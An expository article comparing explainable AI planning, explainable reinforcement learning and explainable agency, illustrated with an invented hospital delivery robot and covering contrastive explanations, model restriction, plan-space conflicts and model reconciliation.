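# What explainable AI planning, explainable reinforcement learning and explainable agency each aim to explain

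## Plans, policies and agents, and the three communities that explain them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it deals with single outputs, such as an image label or a diagnosis. Other systems act over many steps, such as a robot crossing a building, a car driving a route or a program playing a game. Each step changes the situation for the next, so the reason for a step may be its effect many steps later.

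Three research communities work on explaining behaviour of this kind. In all three, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Explainable AI planning (XAIP) deals with automated planners, programs that compute a course of action from an explicit description of the task. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) deals with agents that learned what to do by trial and reward. Research on explainable agency aims to build agents that can give the reasons for their activities when asked.

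### A robot, a parcel and two routes

One invented example will serve for all three communities. A hospital robot has to carry a parcel to a ward. The corridor route takes 4 minutes and the hall route takes 6. The corridor door opens only with a badge, which the robot lacks. Fetching one takes 5 minutes, so the corridor route would take 9. The user waiting for the parcel knows all of this except that the door needs a badge. The robot takes the hall, and the user asks why.

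The robot comes in two versions. In the planned version, a planner computes the route from a description of the building and scores each route by the minutes it takes. In the learned version, the robot learned its route by trial and error. It received a reward of 20 for delivering the parcel, and lost 1 for every minute and 1 for passing patients in the hall.

### States, plans and policies

A state describes everything relevant to the decision, which here means where the robot and the parcel are and whether the robot holds a badge. An action turns one state into another at some cost. It may have preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out. For example, the robot must hold the badge before it can use the corridor. A goal is a condition on the final state, here that the parcel is on the ward.

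Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, give a definition loose enough to cover most of the field. A planning problem has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function δ that takes an action and a state and returns the next state together with the cost of getting there. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from the initial state I to the goal G:

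δ(⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, I) = ⟨G, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ⟩

The sum on the right is the cost of the plan. For the hospital robot, the plan "take the hall" has one action and the plan "fetch the badge, take the corridor" has two.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) describes classical planning as assuming that the agent has complete knowledge of a static world and that every action has one certain outcome. Under these assumptions, a fixed sequence of actions is enough. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent needs a policy, written π, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, a small policy for the hospital robot is "Take the corridor if you hold a badge, otherwise take the hall." This policy tells the robot what to do with a badge even if it never holds one.

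The usual formal setting for policies is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines it by six parts: the states S, the actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The hospital example uses γ = 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

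Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onwards if the agent follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the agent first takes action a, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s and following π

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s, taking a, then following π

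E stands for the average over everything that chance may do. For tasks that end after a set number of steps, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the simpler form without γ, a plain expected sum of the rewards from the current step to the last. Q also obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into what it earns at once and what the next state is worth:

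Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γQ(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from T and a′ from π

If the policy picks a single action in each state, then V(s) = Q(s, π(s)). An optimal policy makes these values as high as possible. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a trained agent generally has a value function as well as a policy, so explanations of its behaviour can use both.

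All of this also applies to planning. Planning researchers usually minimise cost, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise reward, and Moerland and colleagues note that changing the sign turns one problem into the other. A planner can also compute a policy. The fields differ in what the algorithm is given at the start.

### What a planner has and a learner lacks

A planner has a model. In Moerland and colleagues' terms, it can query the transition function for any state and action, in any order, and return to the same state repeatedly, much as people think through several courses of action before they move. An agent that learns without a model can only try actions from the state its last action led to, or start over. The planner in the hospital can therefore work out what happens at the corridor door while the robot stands still, whereas the learner has to drive there to find out.

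The learner also stores something different. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The expression in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the result of the latest step, which is the reward r plus the best value available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. After enough trials the values settle, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. The table doesn't state that the corridor door needs a badge. That fact only lowers the value of the corridor route, and it is mixed with everything else that affects that value. In large problems a neural network replaces the table, so even the separate values are no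 longer visible.

So an explainer of a planned route can look up the precondition, while an explainer of a learned route has to recover it or explain the route without it. The distinction is not sharp, because some systems have a model and also store a solution for every state. Moerland and colleagues call these systems model-based reinforcement learning and include AlphaZero, the game-playing program, among them. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, hold that explaining such agents overlaps with explaining planners. They say that an agent without a model can only explain that its action should maximise cumulative reward.

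### Where the three communities came from

Explainable AI got much of its momentum from a funding programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which issued the call for proposals *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* in 2016. DARPA reasoned that early AI systems, which drew logical inferences over readable symbols, could produce a trace of their steps, whereas the most opaque parts of newer systems were the learned ones. The programme began in May 2017. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency wanted systems that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future.

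The programme included sequential decisions from the start, so Chakraborti and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as originally focused on tasks such as classification (sorting inputs into categories). The call named two challenge areas, which were classifying events in multimedia data and using reinforcement learning to learn decision policies for simulated autonomous systems. Classifiers had the larger share. Of the eleven development teams that Gunning and Aha list, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. Planners with an explicit model had only a marginal place, as modules that a learned system might contain.

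In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) start from DARPA's programme and argue that planning is well placed to meet its aims. A planner chooses actions using a separate model of what can happen in a domain, so a user can understand the model without knowing how the planner searches. Most planners also choose by a repeatable mechanism that at least their programmers understand. Fox and colleagues list questions a user might ask a planner, and they distinguish explaining why the planner chose a plan from the older task of presenting the plan so that a user can make sense of it. They also observe that linear programming is thoroughly understood but its results are still hard to explain without an appeal to authority, so transparency alone may not be enough.

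Sakai and Nagai trace XAIP to a second source, human-aware planning, in which a robot plans around the people it works with and tries to behave as they would expect. Workshops on XAIP have run since 2018. The community aims to explain why a plan or policy is a good solution to the planning problem that the model describes.

The term "explainable agency" comes from *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017). Its main example is a military robot that plans a mission, carries it out with little or no contact, and is then questioned by a human supervisor in a debriefing. The paper names two forerunners: Johnson's agents for simulated air combat (1994) and those of van Lent and colleagues for small-unit tactics (2004). Both recorded decisions during a mission, gave reasons afterwards and handled questions about what would have happened otherwise.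 However, both reacted to events using stored knowledge rather than making their own plans, and Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met their full specification. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) gives a shorter definition, which says that a system has explainable agency "if it can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities." Explainable agency thus aims to explain the agent's own reasons over a whole course of activity.

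XRL has no founding paper of this kind. Researchers developed methods first and surveyed them later. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no earlier overview; six years later Saulières could build on twelve, and reviewed more than 250 papers. The surveys classify the methods differently. Saulières sorts them by target and counts 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières attributes this imbalance to earlier work on classifiers, which explains either one output or the entire model, and from which XRL researchers took both approaches and many of their tools. The shortage of sequence explanations is odd for a field that studies behaviour over time, and Saulières names XAIP among the neighbouring fields that XRL researchers should explore further. XRL aims to explain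 the behaviour of an agent that learned its policy through training, so no author recorded the reasons behind it.

### Foils, scope and timing

The three communities draw on the same few ideas about what an explanation is. The most influential come from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argued that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations instead of the large body of existing evidence.

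This evidence suggests that people's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why it happened rather than Q, which Miller calls the foil. The foil shortens the answer because the explanation can leave out everything P and Q share. To explain why an image shows a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to say that it has eight legs where a beetle has six. Chakraborti and colleagues apply the idea to planning, where users ask "why this plan?" or "why not that other plan?" The user may state the foil in full, in part or not at all. "Why is this action not in the plan?" gives a partial foil, which stands for every plan that contains the action. The hospital user's "why?" leaves the foil unstated, but it is almost certainly the corridor. If the robot took the foil to be staying where it was, its answer would be true but useless.

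People also select what goes into an explanation, picking one or two causes from an event's long causal history, with biases that psychologists have studied. Explanations are social too. The explainer passes knowledge to a listener and adapts it to what they think the listener already believes. In an example from Sakai and Nagai, a user asks a robot for a cold drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" is a good answer only if the user thinks there is still a drink in the refrigerator.

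Miller also reports that probabilities and statistical generalisations make poor explanations unless a cause comes with them. The planning survey does not list this finding with the other three. V and Q are averages over chance outcomes, so if Miller is right, reporting them will rarely satisfy a user, however accurate they are.

The findings describe how people explain things to each other, so it is unclear how far they carry over to machines. To extend them to machines, Miller relies in part on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This prediction is plausible but needs testing on users. Miller also deals mainly with everyday explanations of particular events and says much less about how to describe an agent's conduct in general.

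An explanation can be local, accounting for one decision, or global, accounting for the behaviour of the whole system. For example, a local explanation answers "Why did the robot take the hall this morning?", while a global one answers "How does the robot choose its routes?" In planning, Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a given plan, from global ones, which concern the model in general.

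Explanations also differ in whether they are built into the system or produced afterwards. Some systems are readable by design, or intrinsically interpretable, because their builders restricted them to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is produced later, for a system that wasn't built to be readable. Puiutta and Veith give two examples: the surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the opaque one, and the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input with most influence on the output. They also describe the usual trade-off, that readable systems provide accurate explanations but perform worse, while post-hoc methods don't reduce performance but make good explanations harder to get.

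The trade-off has exceptions. In one of their own cases, a car-racing simulator, a policy written as a readable program had slower lap times than a neural network but steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks it had not seen before. Research may also have shifted towards learning readable policies directly. In 2020 Puiutta and Veith found that most XRL methods imitated and simplified a complex model. Among the works that Saulières groups as interpretable policies, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 train a surrogate. The two surveys drew their samples differently, and the 54 include some work whose aim was performance, so the shift is probably smaller than it appears from these figures.

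The labels don't fit planners well. An explanation of a plan is usually post-hoc in the sense that it comes after the planner has finished, but it can draw on a model that people could read before planning began.

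## Explaining a plan from the planner's own model

The first position in XAIP is that the planning model is enough to explain a plan, with no account of the planner's search. The strongest argument for it is that anyone with the model can check a plan's merits. For the hospital robot, this means adding up the minutes for the hall and for the corridor with its badge. The sums are the same whatever search the planner used. More generally, Chakraborti and colleagues say that a good explanation should let users verify that the alternative they had in mind either fails to solve the problem or is no better than the planner's plan.

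Planning researchers usually keep the model and the search separate on purpose. Fox and colleagues cite planning researcher McDermott's maxim that a model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that it should describe what can be done without hinting at how to search. People who know the domain can then write the model themselves, so an explanation based on the model would help them more than a description of the search. Many planners choose actions by a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal calculated on a simplified version of the problem. Saying that an action got the planner closer to the goal doesn't explain why the planner chose it, because the same is true of almost every action.

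An explicit model is not an explanation by itself, though. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable "just by virtue of being symbolic". A user may be able to read every line of a large model but not work out what the lines together imply. XAIP methods work out some of these implications for the user, although it remains open whether an explanation that ignores the search is faithful to how the planner reached its decision.

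### Six questions about a plan

Making sense of a plan, the older task that Fox and colleagues set apart from XAIP, is not always enough, because a user may follow every step and still have expected something else. The six questions they list are mostly about such expectations:

| Question | What an answer has to show |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Which later action or goal the action supports |
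| Why didn't you do something else? | That the alternative leads to no plan, or to one that is no better |
| Why is your proposal cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | How the two plans compare on the measure the user cares about, which may differ from the one the planner used |
| Why can't you do that? | Which precondition fails, or why no plan can reach the goal |
| Why do I need to replan now? | Which fact the rest of the plan relied on has turned out to be false |
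| Why do I not need to replan? | Why an unexpected event leaves the plan valid |

People can usually see what each action in a short plan is for. Fox and colleagues suggest that if they still ask why an action is there, they probably have another action in mind, so they are really asking the question in the second row.

The questions about replanning arise while the plan is running. ROSPlan, a system that connects planners to robots, keeps a list of the facts that the plan's actions depend on and watches for changes to them. In one example, an underwater robot inspecting a site observed at time 215 that two waypoints were not connected. The plan included a move between them at time 401, so the system could identify the action that would fail and the fact that had changed. Delays are harder to handle because a slow action does not always disrupt the rest of the schedule. Fox and colleagues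 point to existing methods for analysing temporal plans but do not work out an explanation for this case.

### Tracing an action to the goal

A well-known way to explain why an action is in a plan is to follow causal links. A causal link joins two actions when the first makes a fact true that the second needs as a precondition. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the method that Seegebarth and colleagues published in 2012 as a chain of these links, which starts at the action in question and ends at the goal. If the hospital robot had fetched a badge and taken the corridor, the chain for fetching the badge would be:

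fetch the badge → the robot holds the badge → take the corridor → the parcel is on the ward

Chains like this are most useful when the action and its purpose are far apart in time. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure the network. Nobody could have found that reason by looking at the afternoon's demand. In a long plan, one action may support many others, so the explainer has to choose which links to report. Seegebarth and colleagues gave no rule for this, but later work found ways to minimise an explanation's content.

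However, a causal chain doesn't compare the plan with alternatives, so it can't answer "Why the hall rather than the corridor?" The chain for the hall is "take the hall → the parcel is on the ward", and taking the corridor with a badge has an equally good one. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) has the same problem. It constructs a formal argument for each action, which concludes that the agent should carry out the action because its preconditions hold, it leads to a certain state and a goal holds in that state. Once the robot has a badge, this argument supports the corridor just as well as the hall.

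### Forcing the user's alternative into the plan

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) explain a plan by adding the user's foil to the planning problem as a constraint and running the planner again. They write the restricted model as Π × φ, where Π is the original model and φ is the constraint. By definition, every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ, so any rival plan the planner finds would also work in the original model.

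For the hospital robot, the steps are as follows:

1. The user asks why the robot didn't take the corridor. The system puts this into a fixed form: "Why is *take the corridor* not used, rather than being used?"
2. The foil becomes the constraint φ, "the plan contains *take the corridor*".
3. The system writes φ into the model. It creates a new fact, *has taken the corridor*, which is false at the start. It then makes this fact an effect of taking the corridor and adds it to the goal. The robot must now get the parcel to the ward and also have taken the corridor.
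4. The same planner solves the new problem. The corridor door needs a badge, so the rival plan is "fetch the badge, take the corridor", which takes 5 + 4 = 9 minutes.
5. The system checks the rival plan against the original model and displays it beside the robot's plan. The corridor takes 9 minutes and the hall takes 6.

The constraint adds only an effect and a goal, so any planner that supports the modelling language can handle it. Krarup and colleagues wrote similar constraints for six other kinds of question, such as why an action is in the plan or why it doesn't come earlier. The user can ask further questions, and each new constraint can build on the previous ones. The user and the planner need the same names for actions and objects, but the system doesn't need a model of the user's beliefs, which model reconciliation requires.

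In the paper's example, the robots Tom and Jerry have a 20-minute plan for moving pallets around a warehouse. Suppose a user asks a harder question, why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4 for a pallet. Required to include that action, the planner sends Tom to prepare the shelf and then continues as before, which takes 23 minutes. The shelf stays empty, so this plan makes the user's idea look pointless without testing whether it could help. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter constraint, which requires a causal chain from the suggested action to one of the goals. The resulting plan takes 29 minutes and has Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately pick it up again, which formally meets the requirement but still gives the shelf no real purpose.

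The comparison also depends on how well the planner searches, more than the argument for model-based explanation suggests. Planners often can't find the best plan in the time available, so a rival plan may look bad only because the planner did not find a better version of it. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions about 12 benchmark problems, and for 86 of the questions the planner found no rival plan within its time limit. On some of the harder problems, the constraint added by a question led to a better plan than the original. This helps the user, but it also shows that either plan in the comparison may be worse than the best one available. Waiting time was less of a problem, as the median increase in planning time was below 4 seconds for every benchmark problem.

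### What users asked and how they rated the answers

Krarup and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, 15 people with no background in planning watched three short animations of plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot placing objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions. Six of the "why" questions had nothing to do with the plan, such as one about a change of colour in the animation. The researchers classified the other 151, about 90% of all the questions, as local and contrastive. Of these, 75 asked why an action was in the plan, 35 asked why the plan used one action instead of another, and 17 asked why an action was missing. Another 10 were about order and 14 about timing.

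For two of the animations, the instructions limited participants to questions about decisions or actions in the plan. This probably had little effect on the share of "why" questions, because 65 of the 67 questions about the unrestricted animation were also "why" questions. The label "contrastive" is more doubtful. Only the 35 questions about one action instead of another had a specific action as the foil. For many of the others, the researchers took the foil to be the plan without the action, and nearly any "why" question can be read that way. The participants had also watched complete plans in worlds that were easy to understand. Krarup and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Penney and colleagues in which people assessed an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft. Over 70% of their questions were "what" questions, mostly because they were trying to uncover hidden information about the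 game.

In the second study, 20 volunteers used the explanation software to understand the warehouse plan. Ten had the full system, and the other ten saw the rival plan next to the original but without the coloured differences and highlighted costs. Everyone could ask as many questions as they liked and then rated the explanations on a five-point satisfaction scale. The median rating was 4 ("somewhat agree") with highlighting and 3 (neutral) without it. The people with highlighting asked an average of 5.1 questions, and the others asked 3.7.

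Both groups received rival plans, so the study is evidence for highlighting the differences but does not compare model restriction with no explanation. It also measured satisfaction, which may not reflect understanding. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.0000001 for the difference between the groups, but with 20 people, the t-statistic of 5.57 would give roughly 0.00003. The published figure makes sense only if the test treated each questionnaire answer as an independent observation, which overstates the evidence.

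The written comments may be more informative than the ratings. Participants in the highlighting group found the comparison helpful, but one expected a good explanation to show "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". Another wanted an argument for using one thing rather than any other.

### A worse plan without a reason

These comments amount to the objection that a rival plan can show that the user's idea is worse without showing why. Fox and colleagues had run into this problem four years earlier, in an example with two planetary rovers. The planner sends Rover0 to take a rock sample, and the user asks why Rover1 doesn't do it. Without Rover0's sampling action, the best plan the planner finds takes 63 time units instead of 53. Fox and colleagues admit that "it leads to a worse plan" is not a very satisfactory answer, because Rover1 does everything in the new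 plan and the user can't see why.

Fox and colleagues then try further questions. If the plan must include some action by Rover0, the planner adds a pointless drive. If Rover0 must achieve a goal without taking the rock sample, the planner finds no plan. The real reason is that the rock sample is the only task Rover0 can do. It can't reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carries a camera suitable for the picture. Fox and colleagues found this by examining the problem description themselves.

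In the hospital, comparing only the times, 9 minutes and 6, would confuse the user, who believes that the corridor takes 4. The rival plan helps because it contains the step "fetch the badge", from which an attentive user can infer that the door needs one. In a larger plan, dozens of steps may change, and the reason may not appear as a step. For example, Krarup and colleagues delay one of Tom's tasks in the warehouse by at least 8 minutes, and the whole plan takes 7.5 minutes longer because Tom is standing in Jerry's way. They give this reason in their text after studying the two schedules, but their software only highlights the actions that changed.

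One reply is that some users don't need the reason. A manager who wants to know whether a suggestion would save time has the answer on seeing the rival plan. Another reply is that users can keep asking questions, although the rover example suggests that they may need several well-chosen ones. Krarup and colleagues accept the criticism and propose comparing the causal structure of the two plans, leaving out what they share. Krarup and others returned to the subject in *Explaining plan quality differences* (2024). *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as a way to identify trade-offs between measures of plan quality.

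This is therefore a good objection to showing only a rival plan and its cost, but not to using the model. In all three examples, the model contained the missing reason, and the method failed to extract it.

### Conflicts that hold for every plan

Eifler and colleagues (2020) instead looked for facts about all possible plans. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) describe the method and turn it into a tool in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*. A plan property is anything that is true or false of a plan, such as "the same truck carries packages 0 and 2". Property p entails property q if every plan that satisfies p also satisfies q. The tool is for problems in which the user wants more than the budget allows, so some properties exclude others.

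If X and Y are sets of properties, X excludes Y when every plan that satisfies all of X fails at least one property in Y. In other words, no plan satisfies all of X and Y. The method therefore only has to find the minimal unsolvable goal subsets, the sets that no plan can satisfy even though some plan satisfies each smaller subset. It can then answer any question of the form "Why doesn't the plan satisfy p?" by looking up the sets that contain p.

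Eifler and Hoffmann give an example with two trucks that have three units of fuel each. There are 11 properties the user might want and 10 minimal conflicts between them. Some conflicts are obvious, such as delivering the same package to two places, while others depend on the fuel. If the user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid a certain road, the answer is that avoiding it would keep packages 0 and 2 from travelling in the same truck.

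This claim is stronger than one based on a rival plan because it covers every plan within the budget and doesn't depend on whether the planner found a good example. If the hospital parcel had to arrive within 8 minutes, the answer would be that no plan through the corridor is fast enough, but that answer still wouldn't mention the badge. The method identifies which wishes conflict, but the user has to work out what in the model makes them conflict. The user also has to state the relevant properties, and the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of properties.

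In the tool's first test, six planning researchers from one group at Eifler and Hoffmann's own university compared planning with and without the explanations. Eifler and Hoffmann call the outcome encouraging but preliminary. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, a later study from 2022 also found these explanations more effective than no explanations.

### When no plan exists

Sometimes no plan can reach the goal, so there is no rival plan to show. For example, if the hall is closed for cleaning and the desk that lends out badges is shut, the robot can't get the parcel to the ward. Fox and colleagues note that planners are typically not very effective at proving that no plan exists. Even a successful proof may only record that an exhaustive search found nothing, which is hard to turn into a short argument. Chakraborti and colleagues describe several approaches to explaining why no plan exists.

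Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010) look for an excuse, a change to the starting facts that would make the problem solvable. For the robot, an excuse would be "There would be a plan if the badge desk were open." If several changes would work, the method can assign each a cost and prefer the one with the lowest cost. An excuse is easy to understand and suggests what to do next, provided that someone can make the change. That condition is a real restriction in robotics. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) argues that it makes little sense there for an explanation to propose a different state, because whatever it proposes has to be feasible.

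Abstraction removes details from an unsolvable problem as long as the problem stays unsolvable without them. Here it removes the robot's battery, the lifts and the other wards, leaving a closed hall, a door and a missing badge. Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) combine abstraction with intermediate subgoals. Their explanation identifies a subgoal that the agent would have to reach but can't, such as getting through the corridor door.

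A certificate is a proof of unsolvability that a computer can check. Of the three approaches, it gives the firmest guarantee but is the hardest to understand. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) base theirs on a set of states that includes the starting state, contains no goal state, and has no action that leads out of it, so the set covers every state the agent can reach. In the robot example, the set could be all the states in which the robot has no badge and the parcel is not on the ward. Certificates for real problems can be very complicated, so Chakraborti and colleagues see them as debugging information for developers and do not expect end users to read them.

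### Time, continuous quantities and ordinary language

Sarwar extends these methods to hybrid systems, which combine actions with quantities that change continuously, such as speed or water level. Users can ask why an action doesn't happen earlier, later, less often or not at all, and whether the plan could be shorter. Sarwar's tool again builds a hypothetical model and replans. It repeats this step with different limits to find the best alternative plan the planner can produce, which reduces the risk that a poor alternative makes the user's suggestion look worse than it is.

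Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can settle in every case whether a plan exists. When the planner returns nothing, the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or the search failed. Sarwar therefore adds an analysis that can prove, within set bounds, that there is no plan. To explain the result, one of the thesis's methods looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all hold together but can if any one is removed. This is the same idea as Eifler's minimal conflicts, applied to constraints on continuous quantities. Another method, published in October 2025, divides the task at waypoints that every solution would have to pass, then checks which of them the system can reach.

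Most users can't write their questions in a planner's formal language. Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to translate, while conventional algorithms compute the plans and the explanations. One language model turns the user's question into a formal one, and another turns the formal answer back into ordinary language. For example, a parent whose plan includes the children's sports match might ask, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The algorithms look up the conflicts between the parent's goals and return the set {match}, which the second language model phrases as "You'd need to cancel the sports match." A third language model suggests questions, because lay users in a pilot study often struggled to think of any.

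Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible goals, each worth points, with 224 minimal conflicts among them. The 66 people with the language-model interface rated the explanations significantly more helpful than did the 65 who chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates. But their plans scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27 points, against 20.5 for the other group, and the difference was not significant. Among people with the language-model interface, those who asked more questions scored higher, but this may only mean that more motivated people did both.

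The translation also adds a source of error that the planning model can't remove. The researchers reviewed 100 questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the failures, the system either asked for clarification needlessly or answered without consulting the algorithms that compute the conflicts. All the language models in the study were copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how often the final wording correctly summarized the formal answer, so the guarantee that comes with a minimal conflict does not yet extend to the sentence the user reads.

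## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's mental model

With model restriction, the hospital user has to work out from a rival plan which of their beliefs was wrong. The second position in XAIP is that an explanation should correct that belief directly by changing the user's mental model.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that people judge a robot's plan by their own model of the task, so a plan that is best in the robot's model can look wasteful or even impossible to the user. Earlier systems explained plans purely in terms of the planner's model, which they call a "soliloquy". That may be enough for an expert who is debugging the system and knows its model well, but most users don't know the model and won't be convinced by an explanation based on facts they have never heard of. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*,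 a book on this research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) compare this to how physicians explain the same diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

### When a plan counts as explained

The definitions compare costs in two models. Mᴿ is the robot's planning model, and Mᴴ is what the user takes that model to be. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal there. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A plan needs explaining when it is the best plan for the robot but not for the user:

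C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but C(π, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ)

The model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan that meets the first condition. A solution is a set of edits to the user's model, which turns Mᴴ into an updated model M′. In the 2017 definition, the edits only have to bring the plan closer to the best one:

C(π, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π, Mᴴ) − C*(Mᴴ)

An explanation is complete if it makes the plan π optimal in the user's updated model M′, so that C(π, M′) = C*(M′). Sreedharan and colleagues later made completeness part of the definition of an explanation.

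The method represents each model as a list of small facts, such as "the robot starts at location 1", "moving has this precondition" or "this action costs 4". Each edit adds or removes one fact and must bring the user's model closer to the robot's. This rule keeps the robot from saying anything its own model contradicts. Without it, the method could produce explanations that satisfy the user but are false.

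In the hospital example, the user's model has the right times but no precondition for the corridor. In this model, the hall takes 6 minutes and the fastest plan, through the corridor, takes 4, so the gap is 2 minutes. Adding "the corridor needs a badge" to the model closes the gap. The user already knows that the robot has no badge and that fetching one takes 5 minutes, so the corridor now takes 9 minutes in their model and the hall is the best route. This one edit is enough only because the user's other beliefs are correct. If they thought that fetching a badge took 1 minute, the corridor would still seem to take only 5, and the robot would have to correct that belief too.

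### One missing precondition

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The user doesn't see the point of tucking, because their model lacks three facts:

- (a) Moving requires a tucked arm.
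- (b) Moving requires a lowered torso.
- (c) Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The algorithm looks for the smallest set of edits that makes the robot's plan the best one. It uses A*, a standard search method, but each point in the search is a whole planning model instead of a state of the world. If every action costs 1, the search goes as follows:

1. It starts from the user's model. The cheapest plan there has three actions (pick up, move, put down), so the robot's four-action plan fails the test.
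2. It tries each single edit. With (c) alone, the three-action plan still works and is cheaper. With (b) alone, the robot's plan fails, because in this model tucking doesn't lower the torso. With (a) alone, every plan has to include tucking, so no plan has fewer than four actions.
3. It returns (a), "moving requires a tucked arm", as the explanation.

The search tries smaller sets of edits before larger ones, so no shorter complete explanation exists. The result is a minimally complete explanation, one of four kinds in the paper:

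| Kind of explanation | What it contains | Is the plan now the best in the user's model? | Does this survive if the user learns more of the robot's model? | Fetch example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | Yes | Yes | a, b, c |
| Plan patch | Every difference in the actions that the plan uses | Not always | Not always | a, b, c |
| Minimally complete | The fewest edits that make the plan the best | Yes | Not always | a |
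| Minimally monotonic | The fewest edits that make the plan the best and keep it so | Yes | Yes | b, c |

The third question matters when the user keeps learning about the robot. Suppose they accept (a) and later find out (b) but not (c). They would then expect the robot to tuck its arm and lower its torso in separate steps, so the plan would no longer make sense to them. Telling them either (b) and (c) or (a) and (c) at the start would prevent this, since a plan can have several minimally monotonic explanations.

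A plan patch can contain more than the user needs and still omit the correction that matters. In the hospital example, the robot's plan is to take the hall, and the user is right about everything to do with the hall. The user's mistake is about the corridor, which the plan doesn't use, so the plan patch would be empty.

Short explanations take a lot of computing. The algorithm has to solve a planning problem for each model it tests, and n differences give 2ⁿ possible models. Chakraborti and colleagues removed facts at random from the models of three standard planning domains. In BlocksWorld, where the task is to stack blocks, minimally complete explanations needed only two or three edits when there were 10 differences. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search took 18 seconds with 3 differences and almost two hours with 10. A faster version replaces the test for the best plan with simpler checks,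 such as whether the user's expected plan now fails. On two delivery problems, it returned three edits when a complete explanation needed at least five, so some of the speed came from returning explanations that would not convince the user.

### Doing what the user expects instead

The robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing an explicable plan, one that is optimal or nearly optimal in the user's model. The plan must still work in the robot's model, which seriously limits this option. The hospital user expects the robot to go straight down the corridor, but the robot can't do that without a badge.

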